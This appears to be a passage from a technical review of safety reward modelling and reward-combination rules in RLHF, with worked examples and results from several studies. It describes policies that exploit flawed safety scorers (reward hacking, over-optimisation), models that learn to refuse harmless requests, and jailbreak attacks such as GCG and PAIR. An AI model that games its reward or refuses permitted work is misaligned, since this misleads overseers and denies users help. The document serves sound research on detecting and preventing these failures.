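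Changing the written rules changed CSRM's scores, though not always as a developer might expect. When the policy included a category, CSRM marked 84.3% of the answers that violated it as unsafe. Deleting the category lowered that figure by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8. The model evidently applies ordinary safety norms even without a written rule, so a developer who wants to permit something should write the permission down. Results were erratic when a policy both banned and allowed the same content, with the model flagging 83% of financial-crime answers but only 9% of privacy violations.

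### Using the score to train a policy

To test CSRM as a training signal, the researchers used it to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, an early chat model with little safety training, on the five CoSApien policies. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a separate helpfulness score. The table compares CSRM with the plain Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model as the safety scorer, using the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE++. Each cell gives the trained policy's safety, its helpfulness and a combined score based on their product.

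| Client | Plain Llama as scorer | CSRM as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Book publisher | 0.916 / 3.80 / 3.48 | 0.766 / 4.75 / 3.60 |
| Film production | 0.866 / 3.49 / 3.11 | 0.810 / 4.93 / 3.98 |
| Game studio | 0.869 / 3.59 / 3.10 | 0.797 / 4.72 / 3.71 |
| Language learning | 0.931 / 3.04 / 2.83 | 0.825 / 4.71 / 3.88 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.941 / 4.12 / 3.90 | 0.850 / 4.89 / 4.17 |

CSRM always had the higher combined score, but the plain Llama scorer always produced the safer policy. Plain Llama averaged 0.90 on safety and 3.6 on helpfulness, while CSRM averaged 0.81 and 4.8. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the plain Llama baseline was overly conservative, and its low helpfulness is consistent with that. Still, the drop in safety is large, and a developer with little tolerance for violations could reasonably prefer the baseline.

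The trade-off depends on the training setup. The researchers varied the emphasis on safety for only one client, the book publisher, and CSRM gave the better balance at every setting they tried. The safety gap nearly disappeared under reward distillation, an alternative method that fits the policy to the scores of stored answers. With this method, CSRM's safety score was at most 0.005 below the baseline's for all five clients and clearly higher for two.

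### Using a guard model's probability

A developer may not need to train a dedicated reward model. An existing guard model already outputs a probability that an answer is safe, which the developer could use as the reward.

Jiang and colleagues argue against this. A guard model is trained to give verdicts, so its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. If a policy writes eight answers to one prompt and the guard model rates them all between 0.998 and 0.999, the scores barely help determine which to reinforce. Some algorithms make this worse by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences until they count as much as real ones.

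Two experiments seem to support the argument, although neither isolates the shape of the scores. When Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 instead of CSRM as the safety scorer with REINFORCE++, the policies were less safe and less helpful for every client. (Two of the reported Llama Guard rows are identical, so one may be a copying error.) But Llama Guard 3 is also bad at following custom rules, with an F1 of 0.131 on DynaBench, which alone could explain the result.

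Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the logits of a safety classifier, and the policy's harmlessness improved much less. Logits, unlike probabilities, are not squeezed towards 0 and 1, so probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become logits of 4.6 and 6.9. Since the wider scale didn't solve the problem, the classifier may never have learned how much worse one harmful answer is than another.

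More recent work shows that a guard model's probabilities can work as rewards. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B directly as rewards to train two DeepSeek models that write out their reasoning before answering. The training used 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts.

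Rewarding only the final answer raised the 8B model's share of safe answers from 79.8% to 98.8% on ordinary harmful prompts, and from 87.9% to 99.4% when an attacker supplied the opening of the model's reasoning. The full method, which also rewards safe reasoning, produced safer reasoning but scored a few points lower on answer safety. A different guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged the test answers, so the gains did not come simply from the policy overfitting to the model that scored it in training.

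This worked partly because Zhou and colleagues used the guard model only on harmful prompts and a separate 32B judge on harmless ones. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 for unnecessary refusal, and higher scores reduced the reward. With the full method, the 8B model's helpfulness on XSTest rose from 66.5% to 88.0%, and its mathematics scores held steady.

The rules were also conventional, close to what guard models learn in training. The probabilities were not always extreme, and the researchers mention that reasoning that went along with a harmful request without giving explicit instructions could still receive about 0.3. A guard model's probability therefore looks like a reasonable first choice when the developer's rules resemble the guard model's own and something else discourages refusals. None of these studies compared it with a trained reward model under those conditions.

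### Asking a judge

A developer can also prompt a general-purpose model to grade each answer. This requires no training, and the developer can change the rules by editing the prompt. Jiang and colleagues object that judges that reason at length often produce confidence scores that differ too little between good and bad answers.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the sum of four grades as the reward, rather than a single confidence score. GPT-4o graded each response to a harmful prompt on whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether the response was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the answer offered useful advice. To make the grades more consistent, another model wrote guidelines for each prompt in advance, such as a list of harmful details that a bad answer might contain.

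With this method, a 7B model averaged 92.8% across the safety tests, compared with 83.5% for PPO and 78.7% for GRPO, a related algorithm, both of which used a single safe-or-unsafe signal. Most of the lead over PPO came from a test of safe reasoning. On plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the method scored 99.0% and PPO 98.4%. The method also included a warm-up stage, selected training prompts by difficulty and protected the model's general reasoning, so the gains can't all be attributed to the judge.

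When the researchers removed the grade for harmful content, the StrongREJECT score fell from about 99% to 78%, a larger drop than for any other grade they removed.

A model trained with a detailed judge can still refuse too many harmless prompts. After safety training without harmless prompts, the 7B model refused 47.7% of harmless test prompts, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training data, with matching grades for helpful answers, cut the rate to 22.3% but lowered average safety from 99.0% to 96.1%. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the 671B DeepSeek-R1, so a prompted judge can supply rewards for very large models. However, the method requires a powerful model to grade every sampled answer on several counts.

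### Breaking the rules into yes-or-no questions

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a more structured form of judging to address a problem in human labelling. When users were at risk of self-harm, some annotators had preferred answers that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a habit means relabelling data. The researchers instead broke their safety policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true.

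The total reward adds these probabilities to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of the probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. There were about 20 of them for each type of response: a firm refusal, a gentler refusal for self-harm, or a full answer. To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and minimised a hinge loss:

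loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model scores bomb-making instructions at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 0.5. Without any rules, the loss is 2.5. A weight of +1.5 on refusing and −1.5 on complying raises the refusal's total to 2.0 and lowers the instructions' total to 0.5, so the loss falls to zero. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers used only 518 human-labelled answers, to refine the grading prompts.

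In a human evaluation, the policy trained with these rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided over-refusal 97.0% of the time. A policy trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The harmonic mean of the two rates, which Mu and colleagues call F1, is 97.1 for the first policy and 91.7 for the second.

That comparison favours the rules, but a policy can score well on F1 without being very safe. A policy with no safety training scored 95.8, higher than the one that never produced unsafe content. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, the policy with no safety training was safe only 69.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the policy trained with rules and 99.8% for the one trained on human labels. Training with rules therefore produced a somewhat less safe policy than training on human labels, but one with far fewer needless refusals.

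The human-labeled data also contained too few examples of bad refusals, a flaw that more care might have avoided. As a result, the policy refused every harmless test prompt in the first attempt, and the researchers had to repair the dataset. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human labels cut over-refusal by 16%.

Grader size had a much larger effect here than in Jiang and colleagues' trained models. On the 518 labelled answers, the largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, was correct on 93.6% of the statements, compared with 74.8% for the next largest and 43.8% for the smallest. Policies trained with weaker graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

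## Combining safety and helpfulness scores in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs one reward for each answer, but a developer who has trained a safety reward model usually has separate scores for safety and helpfulness. Han and colleagues used a weighted sum of the scores, while Jiang and colleagues multiplied theirs. The choice of method matters a great deal when extra detail makes an answer both more useful and more dangerous, because the most helpful answer is then not the safest.

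### Five rules and one example

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work, and the policy writes three answers. Answer A gives detailed instructions and scores 0.9 for helpfulness (h) and 0.1 for safety (s). Answer B describes well-known methods in general terms and scores 0.6 and 0.9. Answer C politely refuses and scores 0.2 and 1.0. Training moves the policy towards whichever answer comes first under the developer's rule. Researchers have used at least five:

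- A weighted sum adds the scores: (1 − w)h + ws.
- A switch uses one score or the other. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers and used s alone as the reward on those. On other prompts the reward was h, unless s fell below 0.15, in which case it was s.
- A constraint maximises helpfulness while limiting average harm. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues did this with a reward of the form h − λ · cost, where training adjusts the multiplier λ.
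- A product multiplies the scores: h · s. OpenAI uses it in a method called safe-completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.
- Separate rewards use s on prompts labelled harmful and h on prompts labelled harmless, as Kim, Tajwar and colleagues did in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025).

The table shows each rule applied to the three answers. The constraint uses a cost of 0.5 − s, so an answer with s = 0.5 is on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

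| Rule | A | B | C | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | B |
| Switch, tagged prompt | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | C |
| Switch, untagged prompt | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B |
| Constraint, λ = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.30 | A |
| Constraint, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | B |
| Constraint, λ = 5 | −1.10 | 2.60 | 2.70 | C |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.20 | B |
| Separate rewards, harmful prompt | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | C |
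| Separate rewards, harmless prompt | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |

The sum and the product both rank B first, but they differ on extreme answers. With equal weights, the sum gives 0.5 to an answer that is perfectly helpful but completely unsafe, and also to one that is perfectly safe but useless. The product gives both zero. The sum also needs a weight, and B ranks first here only if the weight on safety is between about 0.27 and 0.8. The product has no weight to tune, but it works only if neither score can be negative. Ordinary reward models can produce negative scores, and multiplying −2 by −2 would give a bad answer a reward of 4.

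Meta's switch uses only one of the two scores at a time. On tagged prompts it ignores helpfulness, so a curt refusal can beat a careful answer. On untagged prompts it ignores safety unless the safety score is below 0.15. If A's safety score were 0.16 instead of 0.1, its reward would jump from 0.1 to 0.9 and A would come first. Meta's tests suggest that the safety model often missed unsafe answers. At the 0.15 threshold, it flagged only 55% of them, although 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

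Separate rewards depend even more on how the developer labels the prompt, since changing the label changes the top answer from C to A. A request for a bomb recipe is easy to label, but a question about how car thieves work could reasonably get either label. Still, developers need labels only for the training prompts, not for those users send later.

Under the constraint, A ranks first when λ is below 0.375, B when λ is between 0.375 and 4, and C when λ is above 4. For any fixed λ this is another weighted sum, but Safe RLHF differs in how it changes λ.

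### One training step in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues began with a stricter goal, which was to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce that, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average R(x, y), subject to average C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

R is the helpfulness reward, and C is the cost model's score, which is positive for harmful answers. The constant d sets the limit on the average cost, so with d = 3 the average must be −3 or lower.

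The Lagrangian method turns this into a contest between two updates. One changes the policy to increase R − λC, and the other raises λ whenever the average cost is over the limit. A single training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch. Dai and colleagues set the temperature at 1.2 to make the answers varied.
2. The reward model and the cost model each score the finished answers. Each score applies to the answer's last token, and earlier tokens get zero.
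3. Each token also incurs the usual charge for drifting from the starting model. The algorithm subtracts half of this charge from the reward and adds the other half to the cost.
4. The algorithm estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better the result was than expected at that point. It does this once for reward and once for cost.
5. PPO adjusts the policy to favour tokens with a high value of (reward advantage − λ · cost advantage) / (1 + λ). It limits how much any token's probability can gain from one update.
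6. The algorithm updates λ using a moving average of recent costs.

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing as λ grows. It also explains why the penalty for drifting from the starting policy is split in two. The combined penalty is (β/2 + λβ/2)/(1 + λ), which equals β/2 for any λ, so putting more weight on harm doesn't weaken it. Dai and colleagues also kept training the policy on ordinary instruction data alongside these steps.

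The update to λ is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

where α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. Suppose α is 0.04, d is 3, λ is 0.5 and the average cost is −1. The average answer is on the safe side of zero, but the average cost is still 2 above the limit. The logarithm therefore rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, and λ goes from 0.50 to 0.52. If the average cost then fell to −5, λ would drop back to about 0.50 and helpfulness would count for slightly more.

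Because λ also appears on the right-hand side of the update, it changes slowly when it is small. The same excess cost would raise λ by 4% at 0.5 but by only 0.4% at 0.05. λ shrinks while a policy is safe, so after a long safe period the policy could become less safe for a while before the penalty grew large enough to correct it.

### Three rounds in 2023

Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds, starting with Alpaca-7B, an early chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA. Each later round started from the previous round's model. They set the limit on average cost at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

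Human labellers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the researchers' own test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale correspond to beating it about 89% and 80% of the time. When GPT-4 compared the answers instead, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

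The first two rounds of training mostly reduced harm. By the third, the model was already fairly safe, and training mostly increased helpfulness while keeping the great majority of answers harmless. The constraint is meant to produce this shift.

These results are for the whole process, including the changes to the prompts and labels between rounds, so they don't show how much the moving multiplier contributed. To measure this, the researchers compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF on both.

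That is reasonable evidence for adjusting the weight during training, although testing seven widely spaced values doesn't rule out a good fixed weight between them. Even if one exists, a developer would have to find it by trial and error, and might have to search again after changing the prompts or the reward model. With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on harm, which is easier to interpret than a weight, but how meaningful that limit is depends on how well the cost model's zero separates harmless responses from harmful ones.

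### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Limiting the average cost lets an extremely cautious reply to one user offset a harmful reply to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, if a policy answers two prompts with costs of −3 and +1, the average is −1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

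The same thing can happen with a single prompt. In the example above, A has a cost of 0.4 and B has a cost of −0.4. A policy that gives each answer half the time has an average cost of zero and an average helpfulness of 0.75, compared with 0.6 for always giving B. Ignoring the drift penalty, this mixture is the best policy the constraint allows, even though half of its answers are instructions for stealing cars.

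Peng and colleagues showed the problem in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average constraint made it no safer, because the constraint was already met and so did not trigger a heavier penalty for unsafe answers.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only costs above zero:

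maximise average [R(x, y) − λ · max(C(x, y), 0)], less the usual drift charge

The costs of −3 and +1 now become 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the unsafe answer is still penalised. In the three-answer example, B and C both have a penalty of zero, and B ranks first for any λ above 0.75, however large. Under the average constraint, a large λ instead favours C, the refusal, because it is slightly safer than B.

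PPO uses advantages rather than raw costs, and an unsafe answer can still be better than expected. Peng and colleagues therefore split each batch by the sign of the cost. They trained on safe answers for helpfulness alone and on unsafe answers for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost. Their λ grows with the average of max(C, 0), up to a ceiling, and never decreases.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. In the table, change in helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model. A cost model judged the answers in the fourth column and GPT-4 judged those in the fifth, and the prompts for the two columns were mostly different.

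| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
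| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama 3.2 3B clearly shows compensation. Its average cost was −6.92, far below zero, yet the cost model classified 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO reduced that share to under 9% with no loss of helpfulness.

The cost model probably overstates RePO's safety, since RePO was trained on that model's scores. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe but also ranked RePO first, so the ranking doesn't depend on the cost model alone. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rectified cost, because a λ that can't fall also pushes towards safety. Peng and colleagues didn't report a separate test of over-refusal.

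RePO also removes any incentive to keep an answer's cost well below zero. It treats a cost of −0.1 as just as acceptable as a cost of −5, although a small error in the cost model could mean that the first answer is actually harmful. A developer with an unreliable cost model might want to start the penalty at a cost below zero.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned mainly to decide whether to refuse, and that decision could depend on the prompt's wording. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the prompt phrased as a calculation but refused the one that began "Tell me how to". GPT-5 responded to the calculation prompt by withholding the figures, pointing to fire-safety standards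 and manufacturers' data, and offering to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

Requests like this are dual-use because they have legitimate purposes, but a detailed answer could also help someone cause harm. Training a model either to refuse or to comply forces a choice between serving legitimate users and preventing harm, so OpenAI switched to assessing the safety of the answer rather than the prompt. It also rewrote its safety policy on illicit behaviour to judge responses by whether they would make harm materially easier. The revised policy permits a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed guidance. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

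Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant safety policy and chooses between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. OpenAI filters out unsafe examples and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompt so that the model has to learn to recall it.

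The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward h · s, where h is the helpfulness score and s is the safety score. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score is high if the answer is either directly or indirectly helpful. A directly helpful answer does what the user asked, while an indirectly helpful one serves the user's underlying goals and well-being in other ways, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative.

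Indirect helpfulness lets the policy earn a good reward by refusing well. Without it, the product of the two scores would be close to zero for a refusal, even when refusing is the only safe choice. If answer C included reasons for the refusal and suggested ways to protect a car, its helpfulness might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Its reward would then be 0.60, more than B's 0.54.

### Comparing safe-completions with refusal training

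For a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is more realistic but less informative about the method, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

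In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts overall. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, a decline that Yuan and colleagues think consists mostly of less serious failures. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

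The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts may come from more constructive refusals rather than from giving more of the requested information. On the rating scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3. Safe-completion training rewards the model for adding such advice and alternatives, which can raise its score by a point.

The remaining failures were also less serious. A separate grader, which didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, rated the unsafe answers for the severity and likelihood of harm. In both comparisons, a smaller share of the safe-completion models' unsafe answers had moderate or high ratings. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had a moderate or high rating, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two models were about equally safe, and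 the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness.

Human reviewers, who also worked without the policy, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

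The number of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Safety improved modestly and helpfulness substantially, and human judgments broadly agree with the automated ones.

The controlled experiment is good evidence for the method as a whole but not for multiplying the two scores in particular. The two models differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their reward, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test a weighted sum of them. Some of the benefit may come from rewarding indirect helpfulness, which a developer could do under any of the five rules.

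### Safe-completions in later models

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card, a public report on the model's safety, that all GPT-5 models used safe-completions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, described the overall safety approach as largely unchanged.

By 2026 "safe completions" had also become a heading for test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section with this heading that covers challenging prompts, users under 18 and models acting as agents. The heading also appears in two OpenAI publications from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This suggests that the goal has lasted, but it is weak evidence about the reward formula used in training.

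OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI built its set of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models had not handled well, so the set is useful for comparing models but not for estimating everyday failure rates.

Plain refusal is still useful in some cases. To counter misuse in cyberattacks, OpenAI says it combines trained refusals with separate classifiers and later detection of abuse. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

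### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues adopted separate rewards after a simpler approach failed. They were training a small model to reason about safety before answering, and at first they used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The model soon learned to earn the reward just by refusing. Its answers became much shorter, and it began refusing harmless requests too. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it declined to give instructions, reasoning that they could be risky.

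Their final method, Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS), started from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. They first fine-tuned it lightly on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers to harmful prompts. Heavier fine-tuning made the model's answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to choose from and gave worse results.

The reinforcement learning stage used 2,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Half of the harmless ones were ordinary requests, and the other half came from OR-Bench and only looked harmful. The two kinds of prompt had different rewards:

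- On harmful prompts, a moderation service scored the answer for several kinds of harm, from 0 to 1. If the highest score was below 0.1, the reward was 1. Otherwise it was 1 minus the highest score.
- On harmless prompts, a general preference reward model scored the answer, and a sigmoid function converted the score to a number between 0 and 1.

In both cases, an answer earned nothing if its reasoning was not in the required format. The 0.1 threshold allows other answers to earn as much as a refusal. If the harm score is 1 − s, answer B in the earlier example has a harm score of exactly 0.1 and earns 0.9, slightly less than C, the refusal. A slightly safer version of B would earn 1, the same as C.

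Kim and colleagues tested the models with four kinds of jailbreak and used XSTest to measure compliance with harmless requests. Across different mixes of prompts, TARS gave a better balance between safety and compliance than supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning. It also beat several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The table compares TARS with supervised fine-tuning on similar reasoning. Half of the prompts were harmful in both cases. GCG is an attack that uses the model's weights to search for a string that breaks its defences. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The figures cover only responses in which the model finished its reasoning properly.

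| Attack | Harmful requests resisted, TARS | Harmful requests resisted, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| PAIR | 94.5% | 73.0% |

GCG prevented TARS from finishing its reasoning properly in 31% of responses and the fine-tuned model in 8%, so the first row leaves out many of the attack's effects. In those responses, TARS still resisted 83.8% of requests and the fine-tuned model resisted 78.9%.

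Changing the share of harmful prompts in training has much the same effect as changing the weight on safety in a sum of safety and helpfulness scores. Kim and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 90%, and models trained with higher shares were safer but refused more often and reasoned less. Adding prompts that only looked harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

The evidence for using separate rewards is less clear. When the researchers used the general preference model on harmful prompts as well, the balance between safety and compliance was about as good. The main advantage of separate rewards was that they gave developers a wider range of balances to choose from, including safer models that refuse more often.

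## Testing the safety score and finding where training exploits it

Every method of combining safety with helpfulness depends on an accurate safety score. Reinforcement learning favors the highest-scoring answers, including any that score highly by mistake. A developer can catch some of these mistakes before training by testing the score on a fixed set of examples. Others show up only in the training curves, once the policy has begun to exploit them.

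### Checks before training

The basic check is to take pairs of answers that the reward model never saw in training and count how often it scores the safer answer higher. A good average can hide a weak category, so the developer should work out the accuracy for each kind of harm separately. That takes enough pairs in each category. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

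1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 80% on 100 pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 400 pairs, the range narrows to 76% to 84%. Pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer also need a separate accuracy figure, because Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2-Chat was far more accurate on them than on other pairs.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which features of a text the score depends on. To find out, a developer can change one feature at a time:

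- Write a harmless prompt that shares its alarming words with a harmful one, such as a question about poisoning rats in a barn and one about poisoning a neighbour's dog. Score a full answer to each. The answer to the harmless prompt should come out safe.
- Reword a harmful prompt as a role-play, a polite request or a multiple-choice question, and keep the harmful content of the answer the same. The scores should stay close together.
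- Put an apology in front of a harmful answer and leave the instructions intact. The score should hardly move.
- Pad a safe answer with irrelevant but harmless sentences. Again, the score should hardly move.

A refusal is a safe response to almost any prompt, so a safety reward model should score refusals highly even when the prompt is harmless. The helpfulness score has to discourage needless refusals. The developer should also check that the two scores together rank a full answer to a harmless prompt above a refusal.

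In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the alarming words systematically by replacing each token of a harmful prompt in turn with a neutral placeholder and measuring how much the model's probability of refusal changed. They then asked GPT-4o to write harmless prompts containing the most influential words. After supervised fine-tuning with prompts built around these words, a 7B model resisted 85.9% of harmful prompts and refused 28.0% of harmless ones, compared with 80.2% and 35.3% when the words were chosen randomly. Liu and colleagues applied the method to a policy, but a developer could apply it to a reward model by measuring the change in score instead.

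### How well test accuracy predicts the trained policy

Public benchmarks offer a ready-made version of the accuracy check. In the safety section of RewardBench 2, released in 2025, the reward model has to score one acceptable answer above three worse ones for each prompt, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The RewardBench 2 paper reports that overall accuracy on the benchmark predicted performance well in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but less reliably in reinforcement learning.

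*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that reward models' benchmark results may correlate only weakly with improvements in the models they train. For example, CSRM was more accurate than plain Llama on custom rules but produced less safe policies in reinforcement learning.

The training objective helps explain the gap. In the formula behind DPO, the optimal policy weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), so a small scoring error can have a large effect. Suppose one kind of bad answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's answers, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above everything else. With β at 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it makes up 69% of the optimal policy's answers. A test set of 1,000 answers sampled from the starting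 model would have a 90% chance of containing no bad answers of this kind.

Raising β to 0.5 would cut the factor to about 7 and keep these answers below 1 in 1,000, but it would also shrink every improvement the developer wants. Training may never reach the optimum, because it can reinforce the bad answer only after the policy has produced it. Longer runs and more samples make the policy more likely to produce it.

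### Over-optimisation on the training curves

Over-optimisation happens when a policy keeps gaining reward by writing answers that the reward model rates highly but people do not. Wang and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by replacing their model-based judge for open-ended prompts with a crude rule that gave full reward to any answer containing a refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The policy soon earned almost the maximum reward, but its answers were failing under a separate, stricter judge. Such a rule could still look accurate on a test set where every safe answer is a refusal.

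The reward curve therefore can't reveal over-optimisation on its own. A developer should plot it alongside at least the verdicts of an independent safety judge, the KL distance from the starting model, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts. The table shows the usual patterns.

| What is happening | Reward | Independent safety judge | KL distance | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
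| Useful learning | Rises, then levels off | Rises with the reward | Grows slowly | Stay low |
| Exploiting the scorer | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls | Keeps growing | May not change |
| Refusing nearly everything | Jumps early to near the maximum | Also very high | Jumps early | Climb |
| No signal left | Flat at the maximum | Flat | Levels off | Stuck where they are |
| Drift charge too high | Barely moves | Barely moves | Stays near zero | Barely move |

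The judge has to be a different model from the scorer, or it will probably make the same mistakes. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used a 14B Qwen model as the judge in training and GPT-4.1 to judge the open-ended test answers. Even a good safety judge will miss a model that refuses every request.

### Refusing on surface cues

Liu and colleagues traced blanket refusal through one run of GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose sharply and the model refused more harmless prompts. Its safety also came to depend on the chat template, the fixed text and role markers that surround a user's message. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward was near its ceiling and the dependence on the template shrank, but over-refusal kept growing. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from reacting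 to the template to reacting to alarming words. After step 100, nearly every answer scored close to 1, so scores within each group barely differed and the policy had almost nothing more to learn from.

The run would have looked quick and successful to anyone watching only the reward. The reward model may have been scoring correctly, since refusing a harmful prompt deserves a high safety score. The run needed prompts on which refusing lowers the reward.

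The full DeShortcut-Align method adds harmless prompts built around the influential words and uses a helpfulness reward that penalises refusals. To reduce dependence on the template, it also blocks the model's attention to the template tokens and trains the model to give the same safe answer without them. During reinforcement learning, this extra training applies only to answers a judge has scored as safe.

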